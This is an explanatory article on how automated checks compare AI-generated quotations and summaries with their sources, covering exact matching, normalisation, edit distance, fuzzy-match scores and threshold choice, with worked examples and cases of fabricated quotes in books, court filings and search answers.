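# Exact and fuzzy matching in automated faithfulness checks

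## What does an automated faithfulness check compare, and how can it go wrong?

An automated faithfulness check is a program that compares a text with the document it is supposed to quote or report, and either accepts the text or flags it. These checks are often used on text from language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the models can invent fluent quotations or put wrong figures in a summary. Some checks only search the document for a string of characters. Others calculate how similar two passages are, or ask another language model whether the text matches the document. A useful check has to accept differences that do not matter, such as a scanning error or a curly quotation mark, but flag those that change the meaning, such as a new number or a missing "not".

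Human editing does not reliably catch such faults. Steven Rosenbaum (2026) reported in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that 26 quotations in his book about AI and truth, published in May 2026, did not hold up. The book had more than 400 citations and had gone through five editorial rounds with more than 4,000 tracked changes. He wrote that the AI tools' inventions were easy to spot at first, such as web addresses that led nowhere, false document identifiers and quotes without a source. During editing, however, AI also "fixed" some quotations already in the text, and some of the errors that "read cleanly" survived.

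The New York Times report *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* exposed different kinds of faults in the book's quotations. The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never said the words the book attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* do not appear in it and are also wrong about the science. The words credited to Meredith Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence* were hers, but she had said them in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book. Lee McIntyre, who writes on the "post-truth" world, recognised the first half of his quotation but not the second, which he thought would be acceptable as a description of his work without the quotation marks.

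### Source, candidate and the differences between them

The *source text* is the checker's copy of the document, and the *candidate text* is the quotation, summary sentence or claim that the program compares with it. The result applies only to that copy. A program that searches *Artificial Unintelligence* for Broussard's words will not find them, and its flag will be correct about the book, but she may still have spoken them. Likewise, if the checker has only an extract or a bad scan of the right document, it may miss words that are in the original.

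A *quotation* is supposed to reproduce what someone said word for word, while a *paraphrase* only has to give the meaning. According to the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), a quote should contain the speaker's exact words, in the same order, and name the right speaker. The second half of the McIntyre example fails as a quotation but might pass as a paraphrase. Charlotte Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, reports that The New York Times made the same mistake when it printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as though he had said it.

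Neither case is isolated. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded answers from four AI assistants in mid-2025, and the BBC and EBU found significant problems with the quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that included quotations. The rate was 20% for Google's Gemini and 4% for Microsoft's Copilot, which quoted least. An earlier BBC study, which Nieman Lab reported in February 2025, counted individual quotations instead of whole answers and found that 13% of those credited to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article cited.

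Some alterations to a quotation do much more harm than others. A *benign variation*, such as a hyphen left over from a line break or 1250 for 1,250, leaves the meaning unchanged. A *meaning-changing edit* is a small difference that alters what the text asserts. The amount of rewording is a poor guide to the harm, as two of the assistant Perplexity's answers in the BBC and EBU study show. In one, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and her "no mitigation" to "without any compensation". Almost all the wording changed, but the £8,000 figure and most of the meaning survived. In the other, it changed the European Parliament's statement that EU membership criteria "are not up for negotiation" to say that they "remain unmet". This changed only the end of the sentence but altered the claim about Türkiye.

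The union leader's sentence would be acceptable as a paraphrase but not as a quotation, because she did not use those words. So a checker has to identify whether a sentence is a paraphrase or a quotation before it can determine which differences to allow. It can allow synonyms in a paraphrase, but little more than typographical differences and copying errors in a quotation.

### Whether the words occur, whether the source supports them, whether they are true

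People who ask for a "fact check" of AI output may want to know whether its words occur in the source, whether the source supports its claims, or whether those claims are true. A source supports a claim if some passage in it gives sufficient grounds for the claim, whatever the wording. Almost any combination of answers to these three questions is possible.

A Delaware court case shows how a check of quotations can miss a claim that the cited source doesn't support. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) dealt with a brief that a lawyer had revised with a generative AI tool and filed without verifying the result. It contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. One day after the other side pointed this out, the lawyer filed a corrected version in which he had deleted quotation marks but kept the sentences. The corrected brief still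 cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that the financial stakes of fiduciaries almost always align with those of the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real case about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit, but it doesn't contain that principle. A program that looks up every passage between quotation marks would have flagged the sentence in the first version but missed it in the second, where the quotation marks were gone.

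*AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about content invented by AI, lists these faults as separate categories. Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions. The database contained 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, according to the legal-software company Vaquill (2026).

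A faithful candidate can still be false, because it may copy an error from its source. The technology site TechSpot reported that some accurate answers in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's results, cite a page with inaccurate information, while some wrong answers appear directly above a link to the correct answer.

Stefan Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, measured truth and support separately. Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models, asked Google factual questions with known answers and collected 1,609 AI Overviews with usable citations. One language model graded each overview against the known answer, and a second judged whether the cited passages supported each claim. About 91% of the overviews gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. For 158 of the questions, Oumi also compared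 two generations of the Gemini model behind the overviews. With the newer model, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

That gap is probably somewhat overstated. The correctness grade covered only the answer to the question, whereas the support grade covered every claim in the overview, including passing remarks. The second model was also given only the fragments that Google had linked to, so a claim well supported two paragraphs further down the same page would have counted as unsupported. But even if we allow generously for both problems, checking whether an answer is true clearly can't replace checking whether its sources support it.

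Faithfulness checks address the first two questions. Whether the source itself deserves belief is a job for somebody else.

### Two ways to be wrong

A check can fail by passing an altered or invented text (a *false accept*) or by flagging a faithful one (a *false reject*). Research papers more often use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings swap depending on whether a "positive" is an error found or a text approved. For instance, Webb reports that the support model made 0% false positive and about 3% false negative judgements in a hand check of 25 accurate overviews, and a reader has to guess which of the two let an unsupported claim through.

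The two errors usually affect different people. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise dosing guidance, and a summary gives 75 mg where the guidance has 15 mg. If the check passes it, the patient may receive five times the intended dose. If the check instead flags a correct summary because the guidance was a poor scan, a pharmacist has to open the original and look. That takes a few minutes, though the delay can do more harm when the dose is urgent. False rejects can also lead to false accepts later, because a pharmacist who has opened forty originals without finding an error may not open the next one.

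In law, a false accept tends to burden the opponents first, because they have to read the cited cases and discover that they do not fit. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (October 2026) reports that a New York federal judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. The lawyer who signs the filing can be penalized too. In a Delaware Chancery Court case, Will held that neither a paralegal nor an AI program can take over a lawyer's duty to verify, and she called on the firm to answer alongside the signing lawyer. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, notes that this lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had handed the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court fined him $2,500 in November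 and spared the firm, according to the Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). After a false reject, by contrast, an associate only has to pull up the decision and confirm that the quotation is there.

The harm from a false accept in a search result is spread thinly over a very large number of people. The Miami Herald reported an estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, based on Oumi's error rate and more than five trillion Google searches a year. The estimate applies the error rate on a set of hard test questions to every Google search, so it gives an order of magnitude at best. Some of the harm also falls on third parties. ChatGPT told a BBC evaluator that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during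 his appeal. The evaluator, quoted by the BBC and EBU, called this "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

A false reject in search withholds a correct answer, so the user has to click on a link. That is a small loss, but a company that wants people to use its assistant has reason to avoid it. A refusal to answer is not quite the same as a failed check, but it involves a similar trade-off between withholding correct answers and giving false ones. The BBC and EBU report that assistants declined only 0.5% of 3,113 questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. They also cite the monitoring company NewsGuard, which saw non-response fall from 31% to 0% in the year to August 2025 and blamed this for a rise in false information.

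### A sentence and four variants

An invented sentence from a drug committee's minutes illustrates the difficulty and will be the source text in the examples that follow: "The committee did not approve the 15 mg dose before 12 March 2024." Four candidates are presented as quotations of it.

| Variant | Candidate text | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | The committee did not approve the 75 mg dose before 12 March 2024. | 1 |
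| Negation | The committee did approve the 15 mg dose before 12 March 2024. | 4 |
| Date | The committee did not approve the 15 mg dose before 21 March 2024. | 2 |
| Scan | The cornmittee did not approve the 15 rng dose bef0re 12 March 2024. | 5 |

The dose variant reports a decision about a quantity that the committee may never have discussed. The negation variant turns a refusal into an approval. The date variant changes the meaning more subtly. If the committee approved the dose on 15 March, the variant is false even though the source is true. The scan variant misleads nobody. Its errors are typical of optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of a page image into text, which can turn an "m" into "rn" and an "o" into a zero.

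The last column gives the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the source into the variant. Dropping "not" also removes a space, which makes four changes. Each "rn" for "m" takes two changes and the zero takes one, which makes five. **The harmless variant is therefore further from the source than any of the harmful ones.** A rule that tolerates five changes accepts all four candidates. With a limit of four, it rejects the faithful scan and still accepts all three falsehoods, so it gets every candidate wrong. Rejecting the dose variant requires a limit of zero, which would also reject every damaged scan.

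A human proofreader, by contrast, is likely to notice "Cornmittee" but miss an incorrect 75, because it looks like any other number. Errors that read cleanly got through in Rosenbaum's book in much the same way.

Four kinds of automated faithfulness check are in use. An exact match accepts a candidate only if it occurs in the source character for character. A fuzzy match accepts it if the two strings' similarity score reaches a threshold. The third kind uses a trained model to score how close the two texts are in meaning, or whether the source entails the candidate, meaning that the candidate must be true if the source is. The fourth is the language-model judge, a language model prompted to classify the candidate as faithful or not. Exact and fuzzy matching check whether the words occur in the source, while the other two mostly check whether the source supports the claim.

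## How do exact, normalised and fuzzy comparisons work?

Exact and fuzzy matching compare strings of characters, so a program can run them quickly, without a language model, and get the same result every time. Exact matching requires the two strings to be identical. *Normalisation* rewrites both texts to a common form before the comparison, which removes all differences of one chosen kind, such as capital letters. Fuzzy matching allows a limited number of differences of any kind.

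### The exact substring test

The simplest check takes one line of code. Instructor's *Verifying LLM Citations with Pydantic*, a tutorial for developers who build software on language models, tests whether the quote occurs in any of the source passages. In its example, the quote is "Paris is the capital of France" and the source passage is "Paris is not the capital of France". The word "not" interrupts the string, so the program raises an error. The same test would reject all four variants of the committee sentence, including the harmless scan.

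A string can occur in the source and still mislead. "5 mg dose before 12 March 2024" occurs in the committee sentence because 15 ends in a 5. A developer can prevent this by requiring every match to start and end at a word boundary. But "approve the 15 mg dose before 12 March 2024" meets that requirement and suggests the opposite of what the committee decided. No string comparison will catch this, because the quoted words appear in the source exactly as written.

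The result also depends on how the program stores the source. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database for which a language model extracted traits of plants and animals, such as the lowest temperature they tolerate, along with a supporting quote for nearly every trait. The pipeline had already discarded quotes that did not appear verbatim in the source, but a second exact test on the finished database found only 90.12% of 5,427,588 quotes. Two problems unrelated to the model's accuracy in quoting contributed to the failures. Roughly 246,000 of the quotes came from fields of the species record that the second test did not search. The database also put a backslash before every double quotation mark when it converted the descriptions to plain strings, so a faithful quote containing one could no longer match.

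### Normalisation and its side effects

Normalisation removes trivial mismatches by applying the same rewriting rules to the source and the candidate before the exact test. Some rules carry almost no risk, such as turning curly quotation marks into straight ones or reducing several spaces to one, but others can hide a change of meaning.

| Step | Harmless difference it removes | Change of meaning it also hides |
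|---|---|---|
| Convert to Unicode form NFKC | "fi" as one joined character and as two letters | 10² and 102 |
| Delete all spaces | 15mg and 15 mg | 3 10 mg tablets and 310 mg tablets |
| Join words split at a line end (shown by a slash) | com-/mittee and committee | re-/signed and resigned |
| Convert to lower case | The and the | 5 MW and 5 mW |
| Delete punctuation | 1,250 and 1250 | 1.5 and 15; -4% and 4% |
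| Allow gaps marked by an ellipsis | a quotation with an aside cut out | "did not approve" and "did ... approve" |
| Delete common words | "approve the dose" and "approve dose" | "did not approve" and "did approve" |

Each normalisation step ignores all edits of one kind, however many there are. If a program deletes punctuation before comparing, a candidate can have one misplaced decimal point or fifty and still count as a perfect match. No threshold applied afterwards can detect these errors, because the punctuation has already been removed.

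Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, often has more than one way to encode the same text. An "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The normalisation form called NFC generally uses the single character, and the text looks the same afterwards. NFKC also replaces special characters with plainer ones, which helps with text copied from PDF files, where "fi" is often one joined character. But it also turns superscripts and fractions into ordinary digits. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) includes a chart in which i⁹ becomes i9 and ¼ becomes 1/4. By the same rules, 2¼ mg becomes 21/4 mg, and a dose of 15 with a raised footnote number 3 becomes 153.

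The standard warns that NFKC and the related form NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". The Unicode Consortium's FAQ page, *Normalization*, recommends NFC for general text and suggests NFKC and NFKD for loose matching, but cautions that they lose information. NFKC does not change curly quotation marks or en dashes, so a checker needs separate rules for these harmless differences. It also does not merge a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, which someone could insert on purpose.

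A program also has to rejoin words split at line ends before it turns line breaks into spaces. Otherwise "com-" and "mittee" end up with a space between them, and the program can no longer distinguish a broken word from a phrase such as "pre- and post-operative". Rejoining can also cause a false reject. If the source has "10-" at the end of one line and "15 mg" at the start of the next, rejoining produces "1015 mg", and a faithful quotation of "10-15 mg" no longer matches.

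In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could support answers to clinical questions with verbatim quotes from medical guidelines. Their rules for matching quotes are fairly cautious. The check accepts a quote that matches the guideline exactly, or that matches after the program has put the Unicode in canonical form, converted the text to lower case, straightened quotation marks and dashes, collapsed spaces, and removed the guideline's reference markers, bullets and table markup. These rules preserve the difference between 10² and 102, and between 1.5 and 15. Converting to lower case does remove the difference between MW (megawatt) and mW (milliwatt), a factor of a billion, but this is unlikely to matter in a clinical guideline.

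Zhang and colleagues' rule for ellipses is riskier. The check splits a quote at each ellipsis and looks for the fragments in the source in their original order. It ignores fragments shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones. It therefore accepts "The committee did ... approve the 15 mg dose before 12 March 2024" as a quotation of the committee sentence. It also accepts "The committee did not approve ... 75 mg ... dose before 12 March 2024", because it skips "75 mg", which has only five characters. A language model then judges whether the quotes support the claim, but it receives only the question, the claim and the quotes, so it cannot detect a missing "not".

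*Quote Verification Approach* documents a tool for researchers who analyse interviews. The tool also finds the beginning and end of an elided quote separately, but limits the gap between them. The limit prevents a program from joining sentences that are pages apart, but it does not catch the omission of a short word such as "not".

The practice of deleting common words, or *stop words*, comes from search engines, which often drop words such as "the" and "of" because they are little help in identifying a document's topic. Zhang and colleagues did this in one of the keyword searches that they compared for finding relevant guideline sections, where it does little harm, but not in their check of quotations. The standard English stop-word list in NLTK, a Python library for language processing, includes "not", "no", "nor", "before" and "after". After conversion to lower case and removal of the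 words on that list, the committee sentence and its negation variant match exactly, because both become "committee approve 15 mg dose 12 march 2024."

A program may label a match "exact" even when it has normalised the text first. *Alignment and Spans* documents a version of LangExtract, a library that links extracted passages to their place in a document, in which "exact" covers any run of the same words after conversion to lower case. Default normalisation can also change between versions. Before version 3.0.0, released in April 2023, several functions in RapidFuzz, a Python library for fuzzy matching, cleaned up both strings before comparing them. They now do so only on request, so the same line of code can give a different score after an update.

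### Edit distance

Normalisation can only handle differences that somebody anticipated. A scanning error can turn almost any letter into another, so a checker for scanned text usually counts differences instead of listing them in advance. The usual count is *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The distance is 5 for the scan variant and 1 for the dose variant.

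A program finds it by solving smaller versions of the same problem. Let D(i, j) be the edit distance between the first i characters of the candidate and the first j characters of the source. If one of the two pieces is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a character from the candidate;
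- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts a character from the source;
- D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the two current characters are the same and 1 if one has to replace the other.

The scan variant has "rng" where the source has "mg". The table for this pair has a row for each character of the candidate and a column for each character of the source.

| | (empty) | m | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
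| r | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| n | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| g | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The first row and column hold the starting values. In the cell for "r" and "m", the letters differ, so the shortest route is to replace one with the other, which counts as one edit. In the bottom right cell, both letters are "g", so the program copies the 2 from the cell diagonally above it. The distance is therefore 2 edits, replacing "r" with "m" and deleting "n". Comparing the complete scan variant with its source takes a table of about 4,500 cells, which a computer fills almost instantly.

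The standard recurrence counts every replacement as one edit, whether it turns a 1 into a 7 or an "o" into a zero. A developer can change it to give different characters different weights.

### Finding the best match inside a long source

A quotation is usually much shorter than its source. If the committee's minutes run to 10,000 characters, the edit distance between the minutes and a perfect quotation of one 66-character sentence is 9,934, because the program has to insert all the other characters.

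To find the stretch of the source closest to the candidate, the program fills the top row of the table with zeros instead of 0, 1, 2 and so on, so that the match can start anywhere in the source. It then takes the smallest number in the bottom row, so that the match can also end anywhere. If the candidate is "rng" and the source is "15 mg dose", the bottom row contains a 3 in every column except the one for "g", where it contains a 2. The closest stretch therefore ends at that "g", two edits away from the candidate. Navarro's *A Guided Tour to Approximate String Matching* surveys faster ways to run such searches.

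Checkers for language-model output use several versions of this idea:

- *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) counts edits in words or similar units instead of characters. It looks for the stretch of source with the lowest distance, takes the earliest one if there is a tie, and discards the model's text if no stretch is close enough.
- *TimeStampEval* (2025), which looks for quotes in transcripts, compares each quote with every sentence and also searches the joined-up text for shorter fragments. A language model then chooses among the near-matches.
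- *Quote Verification Approach* cuts the document into overlapping windows slightly longer than the longest quote and finds the window that shares the most distinctive words with the quote. It then trims the window to fit. Its documentation warns that quotes of more than 500 characters may fail.

The closest stretch may be the wrong one, because minutes often contain many nearly identical sentences. If the committee also considered a 75 mg dose, the dose variant may exactly match the sentence about that dose, and the program will report a distance of zero. That result is correct only if the quotation was about the 75 mg dose and not the 15 mg dose, and the string alone isn't enough to determine this.

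Some programs accept partial matches. If LangExtract cannot find the whole extract, it looks for the longest run of matching words that begins with the extract's first word, and gives the result the status "lesser". Rosenbaum's book contains a quotation that Lee McIntyre only half recognised. This rule would locate it because its first half is genuine. A partial match is useful if a person then reads the rest of the quotation, but not if the program treats every located quotation as verified.

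### From a distance to a score

Five edits matter more in a short phrase than in a page, so most checks convert the distance into a score between 0 and 1. With d for the edit distance, the most direct formula is:

score = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

The committee sentence has 66 characters and the dose variant differs from it by one edit, so the variant scores 1 − 1/66 = 0.985. The Instructor tutorial suggests edit distance as a more complex alternative to its exact test. By the same formula, the false sentence about Paris scores 1 − 4/34 = 0.88 against the passage that contradicts it, so an edit-distance check with a threshold of 0.85 would accept this sentence.

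Other libraries calculate similarity differently, even when the names are similar. The `ratio` function in RapidFuzz counts only insertions and deletions, so replacing a character counts as two edits. It divides the count by the combined length of both texts, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. *Minimum Edit Distance*, a set of notes on Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), describes this way of counting as a version of edit distance in which a substitution counts as 2.

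Python's standard *difflib* module scores the similarity of two texts as 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number in both texts. It finds matches by taking the longest shared block and then repeating the search on either side of it. According to the documentation, this tends to give matches that "look right" to people, though not the smallest possible set of edits.

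The result can depend on which text comes first. "Tide" compared with "diet" scores 0.25, but "diet" compared with "tide" scores 0.5. The two words share no block longer than one letter, so the program takes the earliest match in the first word. If the first word is "tide", it matches the "t", which is the last letter of "diet", so there is nothing after it to match. If the first word is "diet", it matches the "d" and then the "e".

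If the second text has at least 200 characters, Python by default treats any character that makes up more than about 1% of it as too common to anchor a match. Most letters in ordinary English pass that threshold, so a character-by-character comparison can miss long identical passages. Developers can turn this rule off with `autojunk=False`.

RapidFuzz has three further measures, each of which ignores something:

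- The *partial ratio* slides the shorter text along the longer one and scores only the best alignment. It gives 100 for "this is a test" and "this is a test!", where the ordinary ratio gives 96.6. When the shorter text has more than 64 characters, the library uses a faster search that may miss the best alignment. The committee sentence is two characters over that limit.
- The *token-sort ratio* puts the words of both texts in alphabetical order before comparing them. It therefore gives 100 if a candidate swaps two numbers and reports that the committee did not approve "the 12 mg dose before 15 March 2024".
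- The *token-set ratio* compares the words that the texts share with those that only one of them contains. It gives 100 whenever all the words of one text also appear in the other.

The RapidFuzz documentation illustrates the token-set ratio with "fuzzy was a bear but not a dog" and "fuzzy was a bear", which score 100. The negation variant of the committee sentence also scores 100, because deleting "not" adds no new word. This measure suits merging customer records, where one entry has a middle name and the other does not, but it is a bad choice for checking quotations.

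The names also cause confusion in research papers. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025) used fuzzy matching to align the passages that language models marked as hallucinated with those that human annotators marked. They call their measure a "partial ratio", but the formula they print is the plain edit-distance score above. That formula gives 0.933 for "this is a test" and "this is a test!", while RapidFuzz's partial ratio function gives a perfect score. Using their threshold with the RapidFuzz function would therefore make the check more lenient.

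### The example scored

The table gives the scores of the four variants, with the RapidFuzz results divided by 100. The RapidFuzz and difflib ratios agree on these sentences, so they share a column.

| Variant | Character edits | Edit-distance score | RapidFuzz and difflib ratio | Token-set ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose (75 for 15) | 1 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Date (21 for 12) | 2 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
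| Negation ("not" dropped) | 4 | 0.939 | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Scan (harmless) | 5 | 0.926 | 0.940 | 0.940 |

The scan has 68 characters, because each "m" that became "rn" added one, so its edit-distance score is 1 − 5/68. The scan scores lowest in every column, so any threshold low enough to accept it also accepts all three false versions. None of these scores therefore solves the problem with a plain count of edits. Raising the edit-distance threshold to 0.95 rejects the scan and the version missing "not", but still accepts the wrong dose and the wrong date.

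Python's documentation gives a rule of thumb that a ratio over 0.6 means a close match, and all four variants are far above that. But the rule is loose. In one of the documentation's own examples, searching Python's reserved words for close matches to "accept" with a cutoff of 0.6 returns "except".

### Characters or words

A program can also calculate edit distance on whole words, so that any change to a word counts as one edit. The committee sentence has 13 words.

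| Variant | Word edits | Word-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 1 | 0.923 |
| Date | 1 | 0.923 |
| Negation | 1 | 0.923 |
| Scan | 3 | 0.769 |

Counting words penalises wrong numbers more heavily, because a wrong digit counts as a whole wrong word. The score for the wrong dose falls from 0.985 to 0.923, but the scan's score falls much further because its errors are spread over three words. The nearest false version's lead over the scan grows from about 0.01 to 0.15. Word-level comparison is therefore better suited to clean digital text, where scanning errors are rare and a changed word is more likely to be a real change.

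*A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* allows word-level edits of up to 15% of the length of the model's text. That permits one edit in 13 words, so the rule would accept all three false versions and reject the scan. This matters less if the program uses the match only to find a place in the source and then shows the reader the source's own words.

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares papers submitted to a conference with earlier research. When a language model offers a quotation as proof that an idea is not new, the system verifies it with a word-level check. The check converts words to lower case and strips punctuation from their edges, so -4% and 4% become the same word. It then looks in the source for pieces of the quotation, called anchors, and counts an anchor as found if at least 60% of its words match. The confidence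 score is 0.7 times the average share of matching words in the anchors found, plus 0.3 times the share of anchors found. The system halves the score if the anchors lie too far apart in the source, and accepts the quotation if the final score exceeds 0.6.

If the committee sentence forms a single anchor, the wrong-dose and wrong-date variants each match 12 of 13 words and score 0.946. The scan matches 10 of 13 and scores 0.838. The negation variant has only 12 words, all of which appear in the source in the same order, so it scores 1.0 if the program measures matches as a share of the quotation's words.

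A measure of how much of the quotation appears in the source can't detect a deletion, because the remaining words still match. The program also has to count the words in the matched stretch of source that the quotation leaves out. LangExtract's fuzzy search does something similar by requiring the matching words to make up a minimum share of the stretch. But one missing word in 13 only lowers that share to 0.92, and a missing "the" lowers it as much as any other word.

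## Where should the threshold be set?

Every fuzzy match needs a threshold, and published systems use values from 0.5 to 0.95, often with little explanation. The threshold only limits the number of edits and isn't a standard of faithfulness, because a misread letter can count as much as a changed dose.

### How many edits a threshold allows

A candidate's edit-distance score reaches a threshold t when the candidate has no more than (1 − t)L edits, where L is the length of the longer text. This maximum is the *error allowance*. With a threshold of 0.9 and a longer text of 200 characters, the allowance is 20 edits.

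| Threshold | 66 characters (the committee sentence) | 200 characters | 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 edits | 10 edits | 50 edits |
| 0.90 | 6 edits | 20 edits | 100 edits |
| 0.80 | 13 edits | 40 edits | 200 edits |
| 0.60 | 26 edits | 80 edits | 400 edits |

A threshold that allows twenty edits in a 200-character passage can let serious errors through. Few passages of that length contain twenty digits, so a candidate could have every number wrong and still pass. Dropping "not" and the space next to it takes four edits, so a candidate could instead omit the word five times.

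A fixed threshold allows more edits as the text gets longer, but a harmful change can be as small as one wrong digit at any length. With a threshold t below 1, the check accepts that single edit once the text has at least 1/(1 − t) characters, which is 10 characters for a threshold of 0.9, 20 for 0.95 and 100 for 0.99.

Quoting more context can therefore weaken a check. At a threshold of 0.95, the phrase "15 mg dose" allows no edits, so the program rejects "75 mg dose". The full committee sentence allows three edits, so the program accepts the same error. To reject one wrong digit in 200 characters, a developer would need a threshold above 0.995, which allows no edits at that length.

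### Scanning errors and one wrong digit

Developers often lower the threshold so that quotations with scanning errors can pass. Suppose that scanning gets each character wrong with probability p, independently of the others. A faithful quotation of L characters then passes an exact test with probability (1 − p)^L. If p is 1% and the quotation has 200 characters, this is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the exact test rejects about 87% of faithful quotations of that length. The 66-character committee sentence would pass about half the time.

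Lowering the threshold slightly prevents almost all of these false rejects. A 200-character quotation has two scanning errors on average. A threshold of 0.95 allows ten, and fewer than one quotation in 100,000 has more than that. But a wrong digit adds only one edit to the scanning errors, so a quotation with one wrong digit passes almost as often as a faithful one.

| Threshold | Edits allowed in 200 characters | Faithful quotations accepted | Quotations with one wrong digit accepted |
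|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact) | 0 | 13% | 0% |
| 0.995 | 1 | 40% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 2 | 68% | 40% |
| 0.98 | 4 | 95% | 86% |
| 0.97 | 6 | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| 0.95 | 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The two percentages in each row differ by the probability that scanning makes exactly the permitted number of errors. For 200 characters, this difference never exceeds about 27 percentage points, and for 1,000 characters it never exceeds about 13. **No limit on the number of edits can separate the faithful quotations from the altered ones.**

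The model is a simplification. Real scanning errors tend to cluster where a page is faint or creased, so the model underestimates both how many quotations have no errors and how many errors the rest have. Clustering would change the percentages, but a wrong digit would still add only one edit.

The faithful and altered quotations differ much more in which characters have changed. Scanning damages at least one digit in only about 4% of quotations that contain four digits, and it may turn the digit into a letter, such as "l" for 1. The wrong dose, by contrast, always replaces one digit with another. A program can detect this without a new comparison by tracing the shortest path back through the edit-distance table to find which characters were replaced.

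Some programs already treat numbers separately. *Adaptive and Multi-Source Entity Matching for Name Standardization of Astronomical Observation Facilities* (2025) describes a way to match observatory names that scores the digits and the edit distance separately. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) checks whether tools that reword AI-written text preserve its facts. Its checker compares numbers by value, so $1.9 billion equals 1,900 million, but it counts any change in value, even rounding, as an alteration.

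The AI assistant that wrote this checker also reviewed its results on 40 pairs of texts. The assistant agreed with 26 of the 31 alterations the checker flagged. It found no altered items that the checker had marked as unchanged, though the checker had failed to extract two altered items. This is weak evidence because no human labelled the texts, but the false rejects were few enough for a person to review.

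### What each error costs

The right decision also depends on how much harm each error does. Let q be the probability that a candidate with a certain kind of mismatch is altered, A the cost of a false accept and R the cost of a false reject. Accepting the candidate costs qA on average, and flagging it costs (1 − q)R. The program should therefore flag the candidate if

q > R / (A + R)

If a false accept is 20 times as harmful as a false reject, the program should flag every candidate with more than a 1 in 21 (about 4.8%) chance of being altered.

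Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 quotations against scans with a 1% error rate. Each quotation has 200 characters, including four digits. Suppose also that 200 of the quotations have a wrong digit, and that scanning turns one digit into another in 0.5% of the faithful ones, as it would if one in eight damaged digits came out as a different digit. The table gives a false reject a weight of 1 and a false accept a weight of 20.

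| What the program flags | Altered quotations flagged (of 200) | Faithful quotations flagged (of 9,800) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference (exact match) | 200 | 8,487 | 8,487 |
| A score below 0.95 | almost none | almost none | about 4,000 |
| One digit in place of another | 200 | 49 | 49 |

When one digit has replaced another, the quotation is altered in 200 of 249 cases, or 80%, far above the 4.8% needed to flag it. If the program can detect only that the texts differ somewhere, the probability that the quotation is altered is 2.3%, so the program should accept it. The argument for fuzzy matching is that when false rejects are very common, a loose threshold can do less harm than exact matching, even though it catches no altered quotations. If a false accept were more than about 42 times as harmful as a false reject, exact matching would be better than the loose threshold,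 but the pharmacists would have to look up almost nine out of ten quotations.

The result also depends on how common wrong digits are. With these costs, flagging a digit mismatch is worthwhile if more than about 1 quotation in 4,000 has a wrong digit. Flagging every difference is worthwhile only if more than about 1 in 24 has one. The digit rule would miss a dropped "not", so a real checker would need rules for other kinds of change.

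### Thresholds in use and the reasons for them

Developers seldom say how much harm each kind of error does. An exception is OpenNovelty, which checks whether a paper's ideas are new. Zhang and colleagues write that wrongly calling an idea old harms a paper's authors more than missing an earlier version of it, so the system withdraws a finding that an idea is old if it cannot verify the supporting quotations. This would justify a strict check of the quotations, but their threshold is only 0.6, and they report no test of that value.

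The published formula is even looser than it looks from the threshold. If the committee sentence is a single anchor, a candidate that matches only 8 of its 13 words still counts as found and scores 0.7 × 0.615 + 0.3 = 0.73. A long quotation with ten anchors also scores 0.73 if one anchor matches perfectly and the other nine don't match at all, because the average covers only the anchors found. The only strict part is the penalty for anchors that lie too far apart, which lowers even a perfect match to a failing score of 0.5.

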